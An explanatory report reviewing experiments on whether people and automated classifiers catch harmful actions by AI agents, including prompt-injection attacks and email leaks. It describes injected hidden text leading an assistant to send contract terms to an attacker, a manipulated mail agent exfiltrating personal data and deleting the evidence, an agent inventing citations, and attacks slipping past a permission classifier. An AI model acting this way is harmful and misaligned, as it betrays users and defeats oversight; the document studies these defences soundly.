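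That 60% is far better than we would expect from the invented numbers in the first section, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants had typed out their secrets minutes earlier, and the chat displayed a reminder when a separate model detected sensitive content. The purchasing manager hasn't just written down a list of secrets and may get no reminder. The 60% also includes anyone who removed even one item, although participants whose agents knew their secrets encountered an average of 2.4 disclosures. The figure is better treated as evidence of what approval can achieve with help than as a forecast for email.

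Having to approve messages also did little to help people notice leaks. Among 50 people who could only watch the agent send messages containing their secrets, 29 noticed, compared with 31 of those who approved every message. A third group of 50 had to approve only the messages that the detector flagged, and 34 of them noticed. That difference of three people is too small to establish that asking selectively improves oversight, though Zhang and colleagues present it as evidence that it does. Fewer people in the selective group removed something, 28 compared with 30.

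Doctors who review AI-written replies to patients face a similar task, with medical errors in place of leaks. In a simulation described in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 messages, four of which came with a faulty draft. They submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors "sent" at least one reply containing an error. The doctors were checking material in their own field and could edit it, so expertise alone doesn't seem to ensure that reviewers notice errors.

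Clinicians in real hospitals, however, use few of the drafts they are offered. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. This low use doesn't prove that clinicians check drafts carefully. The New York system wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the many that never received a reply. A doctor can also discard a draft because it is too long, without noticing an error in it.

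## Experiments with people supervising a manipulated agent

An agent that an attacker has manipulated can finish the user's task while also working against the user, and can then remove the evidence. Li and colleagues studied 303 people working with such agents on a test platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). Participants who saw only a warning at the start noticed something odd 8.6% of the time. A reminder that stayed on screen raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25.0%. In the mail scenario, which is closest to the timber supplier's email, the rate with the interrupting alert was only 15%.

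### Nine tasks and three warnings

Each participant spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, comparing ride fares or answering email. The researchers presented these as ordinary work, and a tutorial encouraged people to concentrate on the task. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, which had carried out the planned attacks 98.9% of the time in advance tests, so nearly everyone worked with an agent that misbehaved.

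The opening notice resembled a cookie banner. The reminder was a small icon and warning beside each of the agent's responses. The alert was a dialog that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

The paper's method section reports that random assignment put 101, 103 and 99 people in the three groups for these warnings, but the results list 183, 60 and 60. Only the sizes in the results reproduce the paper's overall rate of 14.1%. Equal random assignment would hardly ever produce groups that uneven, so something other than the warning may have differed between them. That possibility weakens the rise from 8.6% to 25.0% as evidence for interrupting people.

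The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe them as shares of participants. No whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%, but 47 out of their 549 tasks does. Elsewhere the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, which makes sense if each person had three chances to notice one. The lower rate per task is the relevant one for a single email.

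A third inconsistency is in how the paper describes the 2.7% figure. The introduction gives it as the rate at which people correctly identified an attack, but a later passage calls it the perception rate under the opening notice and compares it with 17.2% under the alert. The perception rates for those two groups are 8.6% and 25.0%, so 2.7% and 17.2% are almost certainly identification rates. If so, even with an alert on screen, people could explain what was wrong in only about one task in six.

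### What people saw in the mail task

Participants had a working copy of a webmail program and an agent to help them review and answer messages. One email, from an attacker, told the agent to collect personal information from the other emails, send it to the attacker in a reply, and delete both the request and the reply.

Participants had no draft to reject, and they only had to acknowledge the alert. Confirmation before sensitive actions, such as sending email, appeared only in the closing survey, as one of several protections participants could ask for. It was the fourth most popular, chosen by 157 people (51.8%), after real-time warnings (61.1%), periodic reminders (55.8%) and limits on what the agent may do alone (54.1%).

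The 15% therefore probably understates how often people would notice a leak in an accurate send-confirmation dialog, which would show the purchasing manager the attacker's address and the contract terms before the reply went out. The first section's formula also uses 15% for noticing, but that figure was invented, and this result can't confirm it.

Few participants noticed the attacks, even though the questions may have raised the rate. The sample questionnaire for the cover-letter task asks whether anything seemed unusual and then, two questions later, reveals that one letter contained manipulated content. If the other questionnaires followed the same pattern, participants knew about at least one attack by the time they answered questions about their second task.

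### The cost of checking

The interrupting alert helped a great deal in some tasks and barely at all in others. These are the four for which Li and colleagues discuss the change:

| Task | What the manipulated agent did | Noticed with opening notice | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Stopped searching and invented its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | Wrote "Universität" for "University" | 6.3% | 40% |
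| Choosing a ride | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Sent personal data to the attacker and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain the difference by how much effort a person needs to find out whether a warning is justified. An alert makes someone stop and look, which is enough in the cover-letter task because the strange spelling is in the text. In the ride task, the participant has to find the competitor's real fare and compare it. Someone who can't do that easily is left with a vague suspicion, and Li and colleagues say that people in this position guess instead of checking systematically.

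This explanation is plausible, but the mail task is an awkward example of it. The agent had deleted the two messages that would have proved the leak, so checking may have been nearly impossible rather than just laborious. A dialog that appears before sending removes that obstacle, but some checks still take the manager much more effort than others. They can compare the Cc address with the supplier's usual domain in a few seconds, if they think of it. To find out why the draft lists the contract terms, they would have to go back through the thread, and the instructions that explain it are in white text that they can't see.

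The samples behind the table are also small. If the 60 people who saw the alert were spread evenly over the three sets of tasks, about 20 did each task. Three of 20 would then have noticed something in the mail task, compared with ten of 20 in the web-search task, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. But the rise from 9.3% to 15% in the mail task amounts to about one extra person. With three out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so this experiment doesn't show whether the alert helped with email.

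### Task-focused tunnelling and partial verification

According to Li and colleagues, the basic reason people miss attacks is task-focused tunnelling, which means concentrating so hard on a task that they have no attention left for signs of danger. One IT professional told them, "I didn't notice any risk alerts as I was more focused on solving problems." Only 24% of the people given the opening notice remembered noticing it, so most of that group took part almost as if they had not been warned.

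A related habit is partial verification, where people check the first few things the agent produced and trust the rest if those are right. A student said they had "only checked the first few things". The purchasing manager could miss the contract terms this way, because the draft lists them after confirming the 14th. An attacker who knows that people read this way can have the agent answer the real question first.

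Li and colleagues illustrate these habits with participants' comments but don't count how many people showed each one. In preliminary research for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who program with AI behaved similarly. They often decided whether to check further by seeing whether the result visibly worked, and they described failures that "snap" them back into paying attention. An email that leaks data may never cause such a failure, because the supplier still receives a polite confirmation and the timber still arrives on time.

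In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 70.1% of survey respondents said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. One interviewee felt that following an agent too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. But users who ration their attention this way have to judge the risk before looking closely, and a delivery confirmation looks like one of the safest emails they handle in a day.

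Self-reported carefulness was also a poor predictor of who would notice attacks. Before the HAT-Lab tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often or always double-checked AI output. These participants perceived 8.26% of attacks, and the others perceived 8.22%. Participants' confidence in spotting problems made no reliable difference either.

Li and colleagues put more weight on what they call a security mindset, a habit of questioning the agent during the task. People who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations perceived 24.29% of attacks, compared with 6.91% for everyone else. But the researchers collected both answers afterwards, and anyone who had spotted an odd result would also rate it as inconsistent. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people were sceptical before they noticed the attack.

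They also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed less than other users. Under the opening notice, the rates were 6.8% for technical professionals and 9.6% for other users. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the groups did different mixes of tasks because the researchers steered people with technical backgrounds towards the coding scenarios. The result is little more than a reason not to assume that IT staff would make good reviewers.

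### Warnings that reassured people

Among people who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert were more likely to report increased trust in AI than those who had seen the opening notice. Several said the warnings were the reason, including one who said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them rather than as a reason to check what the agent had just done.

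Among people who saw the interrupting alert, those who missed the attack rated the session 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while those who noticed it gave 3.96. Li and colleagues cite the high ratings as evidence that users welcome useful friction. That conclusion is hard to accept because the ratings were higher among people who missed the attack despite the alert.

A send-confirmation dialog could reassure people in the same way. A manager who sees one before every email may feel that outgoing mail is under control, and may even assume that software has already checked the recipients. HAT-Lab didn't test this, because its alert warned of a suspected problem and a send dialog usually doesn't. Still, its results suggest that a vendor can't judge its dialog by asking users whether they feel safer.

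### Supervising Operator on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result with a different kind of manipulation, dark patterns, in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. These are interface designs that push people into choices they didn't mean to make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, social media and video websites with one dark pattern each. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks alone and supervise OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight.

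The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan beside the browser window, and could pause the video at any time. The study counted letting the video continue as approval and skipping the task as disagreement. Across the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising.

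Tang and colleagues say that people were less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But their figures show improvement in ten tasks, a tie at 100% in four, and worse results for supervisors in two. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

Much of the improvement may belong to Operator. The researchers had already run it on the same websites without a supervisor, and it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself. They picked it for the human experiment because it was the most robust of the six agents they tested. Supervised participants avoided those 11 patterns 98% of the time, which leaves little for the human to have contributed. On the other five websites, Operator had stopped to ask the user for confirmation. Those five are the nearest thing in the study to an approval dialog:

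| Dark pattern | How it works | Avoided working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick question | Confusing wording leads people to agree | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Bad default | A pre-selected option assumes consent | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | The site presses for contact or data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | Important details look irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
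| Forced registration | An optional account looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The average for these five rises from 33% to 54%. Supervision helped, but people still fell for nearly half of the manipulations on websites where a cautious agent had decided it needed to ask. The drop for forced registration is too small to interpret, since it could be the difference between four people out of 10 and three out of 12.

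Participants often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it. They stopped the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a reasonable way to supervise, and it would also protect the purchasing manager if the extra paragraph seemed odd enough to make them cancel. But participants lost nothing by skipping a task, while the manager would still have to reply to the supplier. And because every website contained a manipulation, the experiment can't show how many harmless runs the same people would have stopped.

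Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Four admitted looking only at the product Operator had picked, so they missed manipulative claims attached to the others. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. It resembles the tunnelling in HAT-Lab, but here the agent's chosen path determines where people look more than their own goal does.

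The display made this worse. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the written plan and the browser, and sometimes missing an action as they did. Thirteen said they had to infer why Operator had made a choice, because the screen showed only what it was doing. Working out the agent's reasons takes attention away from examining the page. A manager who wonders why the assistant copied in an unfamiliar address has the same problem, and may invent a good reason for it.

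### Why the two results differ

The 85% from Tang and colleagues counts manipulations that people avoided, while the 25% from Li and colleagues counts attacks that people noticed. The studies are much closer on noticing alone. Tang's supervisors reported nothing in 66% of cases, so they noticed something in at most 34%, compared with 25% for HAT-Lab participants who saw the interrupting alert. Avoidance was much higher than awareness partly because people could skip a task for any reason, and partly because Operator often did the right thing unaided.

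The agents also differed in whose instructions they were following. Operator was trying to do what the user wanted on a website designed to mislead it, and it asked for help at several of the dangerous points. The mail agent in HAT-Lab had accepted the attacker's instructions, including one to destroy the evidence. The assistant in the timber example is closer to the mail agent, since it has already followed the hidden text when the dialog appears. But the dialog lets the manager stop the action, which makes it closer to Operator's requests for help.

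The participants' tasks also differed. Tang's participants only had to watch a recording, which they could pause, whereas HAT-Lab participants were trying to get work done while supervising. Someone who asks an assistant to answer email usually wants to spend less time on it, so the manager is more like the HAT-Lab participants. A manager with a busy inbox would also face many more prompts than either group did. The next section covers how that affects attention.

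In a third experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each action after reading a plain description of it, including any data, recipient or amount involved. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

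This is a true catch rate, and the second figure shows that people didn't achieve it by refusing everything. They also decided quickly, averaging 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. The result suggests that people catch far more when they see a clear description before the action and have a way to say no. The catch rate is close to the 60% of participants who removed a secret in the group-chat experiment, though the two tasks are otherwise very different.

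People who were asked less often weren't more selective. Another of Yan's groups first wrote general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. This group approved 66.8% of the prompts it saw about unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. The comparison is imperfect because people with rules saw only the actions their own rules referred to them. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under every design, including the one that blocked the least.

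Yan's experiment involved no attacker, and the unrequested actions were easier to judge than an altered email. Each was a separate step with its own description, so participants could check whether they had requested it. They did this quite well when the answer was obvious: only 20.6% allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling, and 35.3% allowed it to read private messages. But 88.2% let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which was also unrequested but looked like help with the trip. By contrast, the purchasing manager did ask for a reply to the supplier, and the contract terms are inside that reply, presented as a helpful note "for the record".

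## Anthropic's comparison of human approval and automated checks

Yan's participants blocked about 60% of the actions they hadn't asked for, but they answered only 18 prompts, all in plain English. Anthropic ran a harder test in programming sessions, where one dangerous command appeared among routine ones and some people had already answered 50 or more prompts. People refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The classifier behind Auto mode, a model that allows or blocks actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

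Anthropic published these results on 7 August 2026, when it announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in Auto mode from 14 August. Later versions start in Auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

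Anthropic reports that testers refused 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. It also says that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
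| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A product that used both human approval and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so human approval adds little to this particular check.

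With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. (Its closeness to the 13.5% in the first section's invented example is a coincidence.) The bigger uncertainty is which commands the testers saw and how qualified they were to judge them. The article doesn't show any of the dangerous commands. Its text calls the participants "professional testers", while its chart caption, as Simon Willison (2026) transcribes it on his weblog, calls them "paid developers". Someone who rarely uses a command line could miss a danger that a developer would see, but a developer might approve a destructive command because a test environment contains nothing worth protecting.

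Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code users do with permission prompts in general, the dangerous commands made them only slightly more suspicious. If they refused 13% of harmless prompts too, they showed no sign of recognising danger.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people at different points. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click through them from the start, and the article doesn't describe how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Fatigue is still a likely reason for the decline, but testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so most of the problem existed before they had much time to get tired.

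Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in the result, because a low human catch rate makes it easier to justify removing prompts. The article says that Auto mode makes models built for long-running work more practical and that Team and Enterprise customers who adopt it ship about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and they are consistent with one another, but an outside group would need the commands and the testers' other answers to check the comparison.

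### What the classifier misses and what it blocks by mistake

The August article doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the classifier in these sessions. The nearest figure is in Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a two-stage check. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and tends to block. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and allows those that look harmless.

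| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. False alarms do little harm here because Claude usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude asks the user.

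The March post makes weaker claims for Auto mode than the August article does. It calls Auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and says that someone who checks every action carefully is arguably worse off with it. In August, Anthropic compared the classifier with typical users, and still recommended that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Both positions can be right, because the 13.6% describes how people actually reviewed, and a careful reviewer may do much better.

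The classifier also does far worse when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk wasn't. The tasks included cleaning up old code branches and cancelling jobs. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). Some of the missed actions may never have reached the classifier, since Auto mode lets Claude edit project files without consulting it. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since then. Still, the difference between the 11% and 81% miss rates shows that the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of test.

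The purchasing manager's request is closer to the vague tasks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but allowed the action on weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a manager who asks for a reply to the timber supplier hasn't agreed to send the contract terms, but the classifier could treat the request as permission.

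Anthropic's August article adds three other tests, and each says less about the classifier than it might seem to:

- Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.
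- Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial failures, including data leaks. Improvements made during that work cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%.
- Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when the same models ran without permission checks. The models resisted nearly everything by themselves, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch.

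The attacks in the third test were also optimised against an older Claude model. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher later got attacks past Auto mode in three or four of every five runs, though the samples were small.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's approval rates and catch rates measure different things. In March, it wrote that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August the figure was 97%, and Anthropic said that a rate this high suggests many users click through by reflex. It acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but this weakens its argument about reflexive approval more than it acknowledged.

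Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts that a reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − (*d* × *c*) − ((1 − *d*) × *f*)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only that one, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%. A reviewer who has the testers' 13.6% catch rate and never refuses a harmless prompt has a rate of about 99.99%. These rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, even though the first reviewer stops every attack and the second stops none.

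The real users refused about 30 prompts per 1,000. If only one of those 1,000 was dangerous, at least 29 of the refusals were for harmless commands, presumably because people were steering the agent or changing their minds. The 97% approval rate could therefore come from very careful users or very careless ones, and only a catch rate would show which. The increase from 93% doesn't show that people became more careless, because Anthropic doesn't describe the users or prompts behind the two figures.

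Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic uses this contrast to suggest that people look harder at other kinds of dialog. That is plausible, because a plan is in ordinary language and shapes the result the user gets, but people also reject plans because they want the work done differently. An email draft is also in ordinary language and shapes the result, so a manager would probably refuse drafts more often than shell commands. Many of those refusals would be about tone or length, so a high refusal rate wouldn't prove that the manager notices leaks.

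Users' settings are better evidence that people get tired of answering permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Habituation and how often to ask

Approval fatigue is related to habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which repeated security warnings produced significantly less activity in the part of the brain that processes vision. This suggests that people may barely take in a familiar warning, rather than read it and decide to ignore it. People can also carry the habit of ignoring warnings from one setting to another. Attention recovers after a break from the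 warnings, and changing their appearance slows its decline.

These findings suggest that a user who sends three emails a day through an assistant has time to recover between dialogs. But if the assistant also asks about labels and spam, the user sees very similar dialogs between emails and gets used to them.

Habituation doesn't explain every careless click. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that some researchers blame users' misunderstanding of what a warning means. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts, but also skipping review when they were short of time. A new design might help with the familiarity problem without helping people who are short of time.

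An assistant can ask less often if it works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where its commands can do limited damage. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code could run commands in a sandbox without asking. This doesn't work for outgoing email, because an email has to leave the sandbox to be sent.

With fewer prompts, the user may also never be asked about the action that leaks data. Suppose users catch 5% of leaks when prompted often, as they did late in Anthropic's sessions, and 17% when prompted rarely, as they did early on. Prompting less often then stops more leaks only if the dialog still appears for more than about 29% of them (0.05 ÷ 0.17). An email assistant can easily meet that condition by dropping the prompts for labels and spam and keeping the one for sending.

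However, people in Yan's experiment weren't more selective when they were prompted less often, even when a model chose which actions to ask about. For one group, the model screened the 18 actions, approved eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the request. Users approved those seven 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on all 18. That difference could easily be due to chance.

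Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, approached the timing of checks mathematically. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. People usually looked at the final result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model calculates how long this takes for every possible next check:

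expected time = time to check + P(no error) × time for the rest + the sum, over each step where the first error could be, of P(first error there) × (time to find, correct and redo + time for the rest)

It then works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that take the least time overall. Early checks are more useful when the agent is less reliable. Suppose a task has two steps, and each check, each step inspected and each step redone takes one second, ignoring the time spent typing corrections. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, checking only at the end takes 1.9 seconds on average, and checking after both steps takes 2.7. If it gets each step right only half the time, checking only at the end takes 8.5 seconds, and checking after both steps takes 8.0.

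In a test with 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the model's schedule to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. This is good evidence for checking long tasks partway through, but weaker evidence about approving an email. Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that a person who checks will see whether the result is right, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do. In their own preliminary study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. They also measure the harm from an error as the time needed to redo the work, but redoing the work does not reverse a leak.

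A rule for sending would have to account for the harm a leak causes. Suppose one email in 10,000 leaks something that takes a company 100 hours to fix. With a 13.6% catch rate, each dialog saves an average of 4.9 seconds of that work (360,000 × 0.0001 × 0.136), which is less than the roughly eight seconds Yan's participants spent on each decision. With a 60% catch rate, it saves 21.6 seconds. The leak rate and repair time are invented, and a dialog also catches ordinary mistakes, but the example shows that whether asking about every email is worth the time depends on how well people check.

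### From shell commands to email

The 13.6% is probably too low for email, mainly because shell commands are hard to read. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt told them too little to decide well. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file, and a command that builds a program can trigger a hidden script that reads the user's login key. Even a careful reading of either prompt might not reveal the danger.

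An email is different because the leak is usually in the text or the list of recipients. If the dialog shows both in full, the purchasing manager can in principle see everything that matters. The manager also knows the supplier and the contract, while Anthropic's testers worked in an unfamiliar environment. Most people approve far fewer emails from an assistant than programmers approve commands, so the early 17% is a better comparison than the later 5%.

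Other differences make leaks harder to catch in email. Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker who writes hidden instructions wants the reply to look normal. Leaks by email are also rare, so the manager's situation is more like Anthropic's test than Yan's, where unrequested actions were common enough for participants to expect them.

It seems reasonable to guess that people would catch a leak like the one in the timber reply between 13.6% (Anthropic's figure) and 60% (Yan's figure) of the time. Neither study measured the rate for such leaks, though, and it could be below 13.6% for a well-disguised one.

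The classifier's 89% may not carry over to email either. In the design that Anthropic describes for Claude Code, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the material the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. This keeps the white text in the supplier's email from reaching the classifier, and it keeps Claude's explanations from influencing the classifier to approve. If Auto mode works the same way for email, the classifier could detect that the manager never asked for the contract terms. But it couldn't tell whether the address in the Cc line had been part of the conversation, because it wouldn't have access to the thread.

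### An automated check on the outgoing email

Cai, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, tested a check designed for email. In their October study, an agent searched private mail and notes, then wrote an email. The 149 tasks and the original checker, PrivacyChecker, come from *Privacy in Action* (2025). Each task had two versions, one with a normal request and one that pressed the agent for exact figures, raw records or sources.

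When the agent tries to send a message, software intercepts the recipients, subject and body. PrivacyChecker, a language model, judges whether the information is appropriate for the recipient. The software sends only the exact draft that passed, and any later change triggers another check. The agent therefore can't skip the check or get one text approved and send another.

In the standard arrangement, the agent rewrites a rejected draft. Cai and colleagues added a step before the checker, in which Gemma, a small model running on the user's equipment, edits the draft according to rules about what to keep and what to make more general. If no version passes, the software blocks the email.

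| | Checker, with the agent rewriting | Gemma alone | Gemma, then checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails that leaked, normal requests | 17 of 149 (11.41%) | 8 (5.37%) | 6 (4.03%) |
| Emails that leaked, pressing requests | 42 of 149 (28.19%) | 32 (21.48%) | 28 (18.79%) |
| Tokens per email on the remote models, normal requests | 58,600 | 36,300 | 48,300 |
| Tokens per email on the remote models, pressing requests | 77,500 | 35,600 | 49,100 |

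Tokens are the pieces of text that AI providers bill for. The combined system cut remote token use by 17.6% for normal requests and 36.6% for pressing ones, because the agent no longer had to reread its whole session every time the checker rejected a draft. Gemma used about 8,000 more tokens per email on the local machine. In the standard arrangement with normal requests, the checker accounted for only about 4% of the remote tokens, so repairs cost more than checks.

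The emails also stayed useful. For normal requests, a model acting as judge rated 92.6% of the combined system's emails as fully or partly satisfying the request, compared with 85.2% in the standard arrangement. In one task where the agent had disclosed exact salary, bonus and share figures, the combined system removed the figures and kept the discussion of the negotiation.

Both leak rates, 11.41% and 4.03%, come from systems with a checker, so the drop measures the benefit of rewriting first, not the benefit of having a checker. Under pressure, the better system still let 28 leaking emails through. The model that counted the leaks belongs to the same family as the checker and may miss the same leaks, and the researchers did only informal spot checks by hand.

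The pressing requests also differ from the attack on the purchasing manager because they were part of the agent's task. The manager makes a simple, harmless request to confirm the 14th, and the hostile instructions arrive in the supplier's email. That might make the manager's case easier to check, since a checker could compare the reply with the request. But Cai and colleagues didn't test a draft with an attacker's address added to it. They also tested only email, and say that calendar invitations and Slack messages would need their own rules.

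## Whether people notice a wrong recipient

If the purchasing manager takes the extra paragraph in the timber reply for helpful detail, the only remaining sign of a leak is the attacker's address in the Cc line. People make the same check whenever they send their own emails, and they sometimes get it wrong even when they chose the recipient.

### How often email goes to the wrong person

OVIC's *Case Study*, from the information commissioner in Victoria, Australia, describes a government organisation that sends over 1.2 million emails a year. In 2024–25, the organisation reported 32 emails sent to the wrong address or recipient, or roughly one in 37,500, and another 13 with the wrong attachment. The true number is probably higher, because a mistake is counted only if someone notices and admits it, and some employees didn't feel safe speaking up.

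Few emails go to the wrong recipient, but these mistakes are common among reported breaches. Australia's national regulator, the OAIC, received 532 breach notifications in the first half of 2025, of which 193 were due to human error, according to Bright Law's *Privacy Notifiable Data Breach dashboard*. The law firm Sparke Helmore reports that 44% of the human errors were emails to a wrong recipient, which is about 85 cases, or 16% of all notifications. Organisations only have to report breaches that are likely to cause serious harm. In Guernsey, misdirected email is the most common type of breach, according to ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*.

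These figures count only the wrong addresses that senders missed, not the ones they caught before pressing Send, so none of the figures gives a catch rate.

OVIC found employees accepting auto-filled addresses without checking them, and copying details from the wrong file when they had several open. *Preventing Information Leaks in Email* (Carvalho and Cohen, 2007) mentions a linguist at AT&T who received a lot of stray mail because he was alphabetically the first Steven in the company directory. It also describes replies sent to everyone on the previous message, including people who shouldn't get the answer. Similar surnames cause mistakes too. *Analyzing Group Communication for Preventing Data Leakage via Email* (Zilberman, Shabtai and Rokach) quotes a 2008 news report that a lawyer for the drug company Eli Lilly emailed confidential discussions to Alex Berenson, a *New York Times* reporter,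 instead of her co-counsel, Bradford Berenson.

In the name mix-ups, the sender had one person in mind and accepted an address that looked close enough. An attacker who registers a near-copy of the supplier's domain relies on the same habit. Checking more carefully wouldn't prevent every mistake, because OVIC also found outdated addresses in the organisation's own database. A careful employee who checked one of these against the database would have found the address they expected and had no reason to think it was out of date.

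### What a display name hides

A recipient field can contain a display name, such as "Accounts Department", as well as an email address. Mail servers use only the address for delivery, and the name can be any text. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) notes that some mail programs show only the sender's name. An attacker can type a false address as the name, replacing the @ sign with a wider character that looks almost the same. The mail program may then fail to recognise the text as an address and leave the real one hidden. This trick targets people reading incoming mail, but a send-confirmation dialog that copied names from the thread could also show the manager a name the attacker had chosen.

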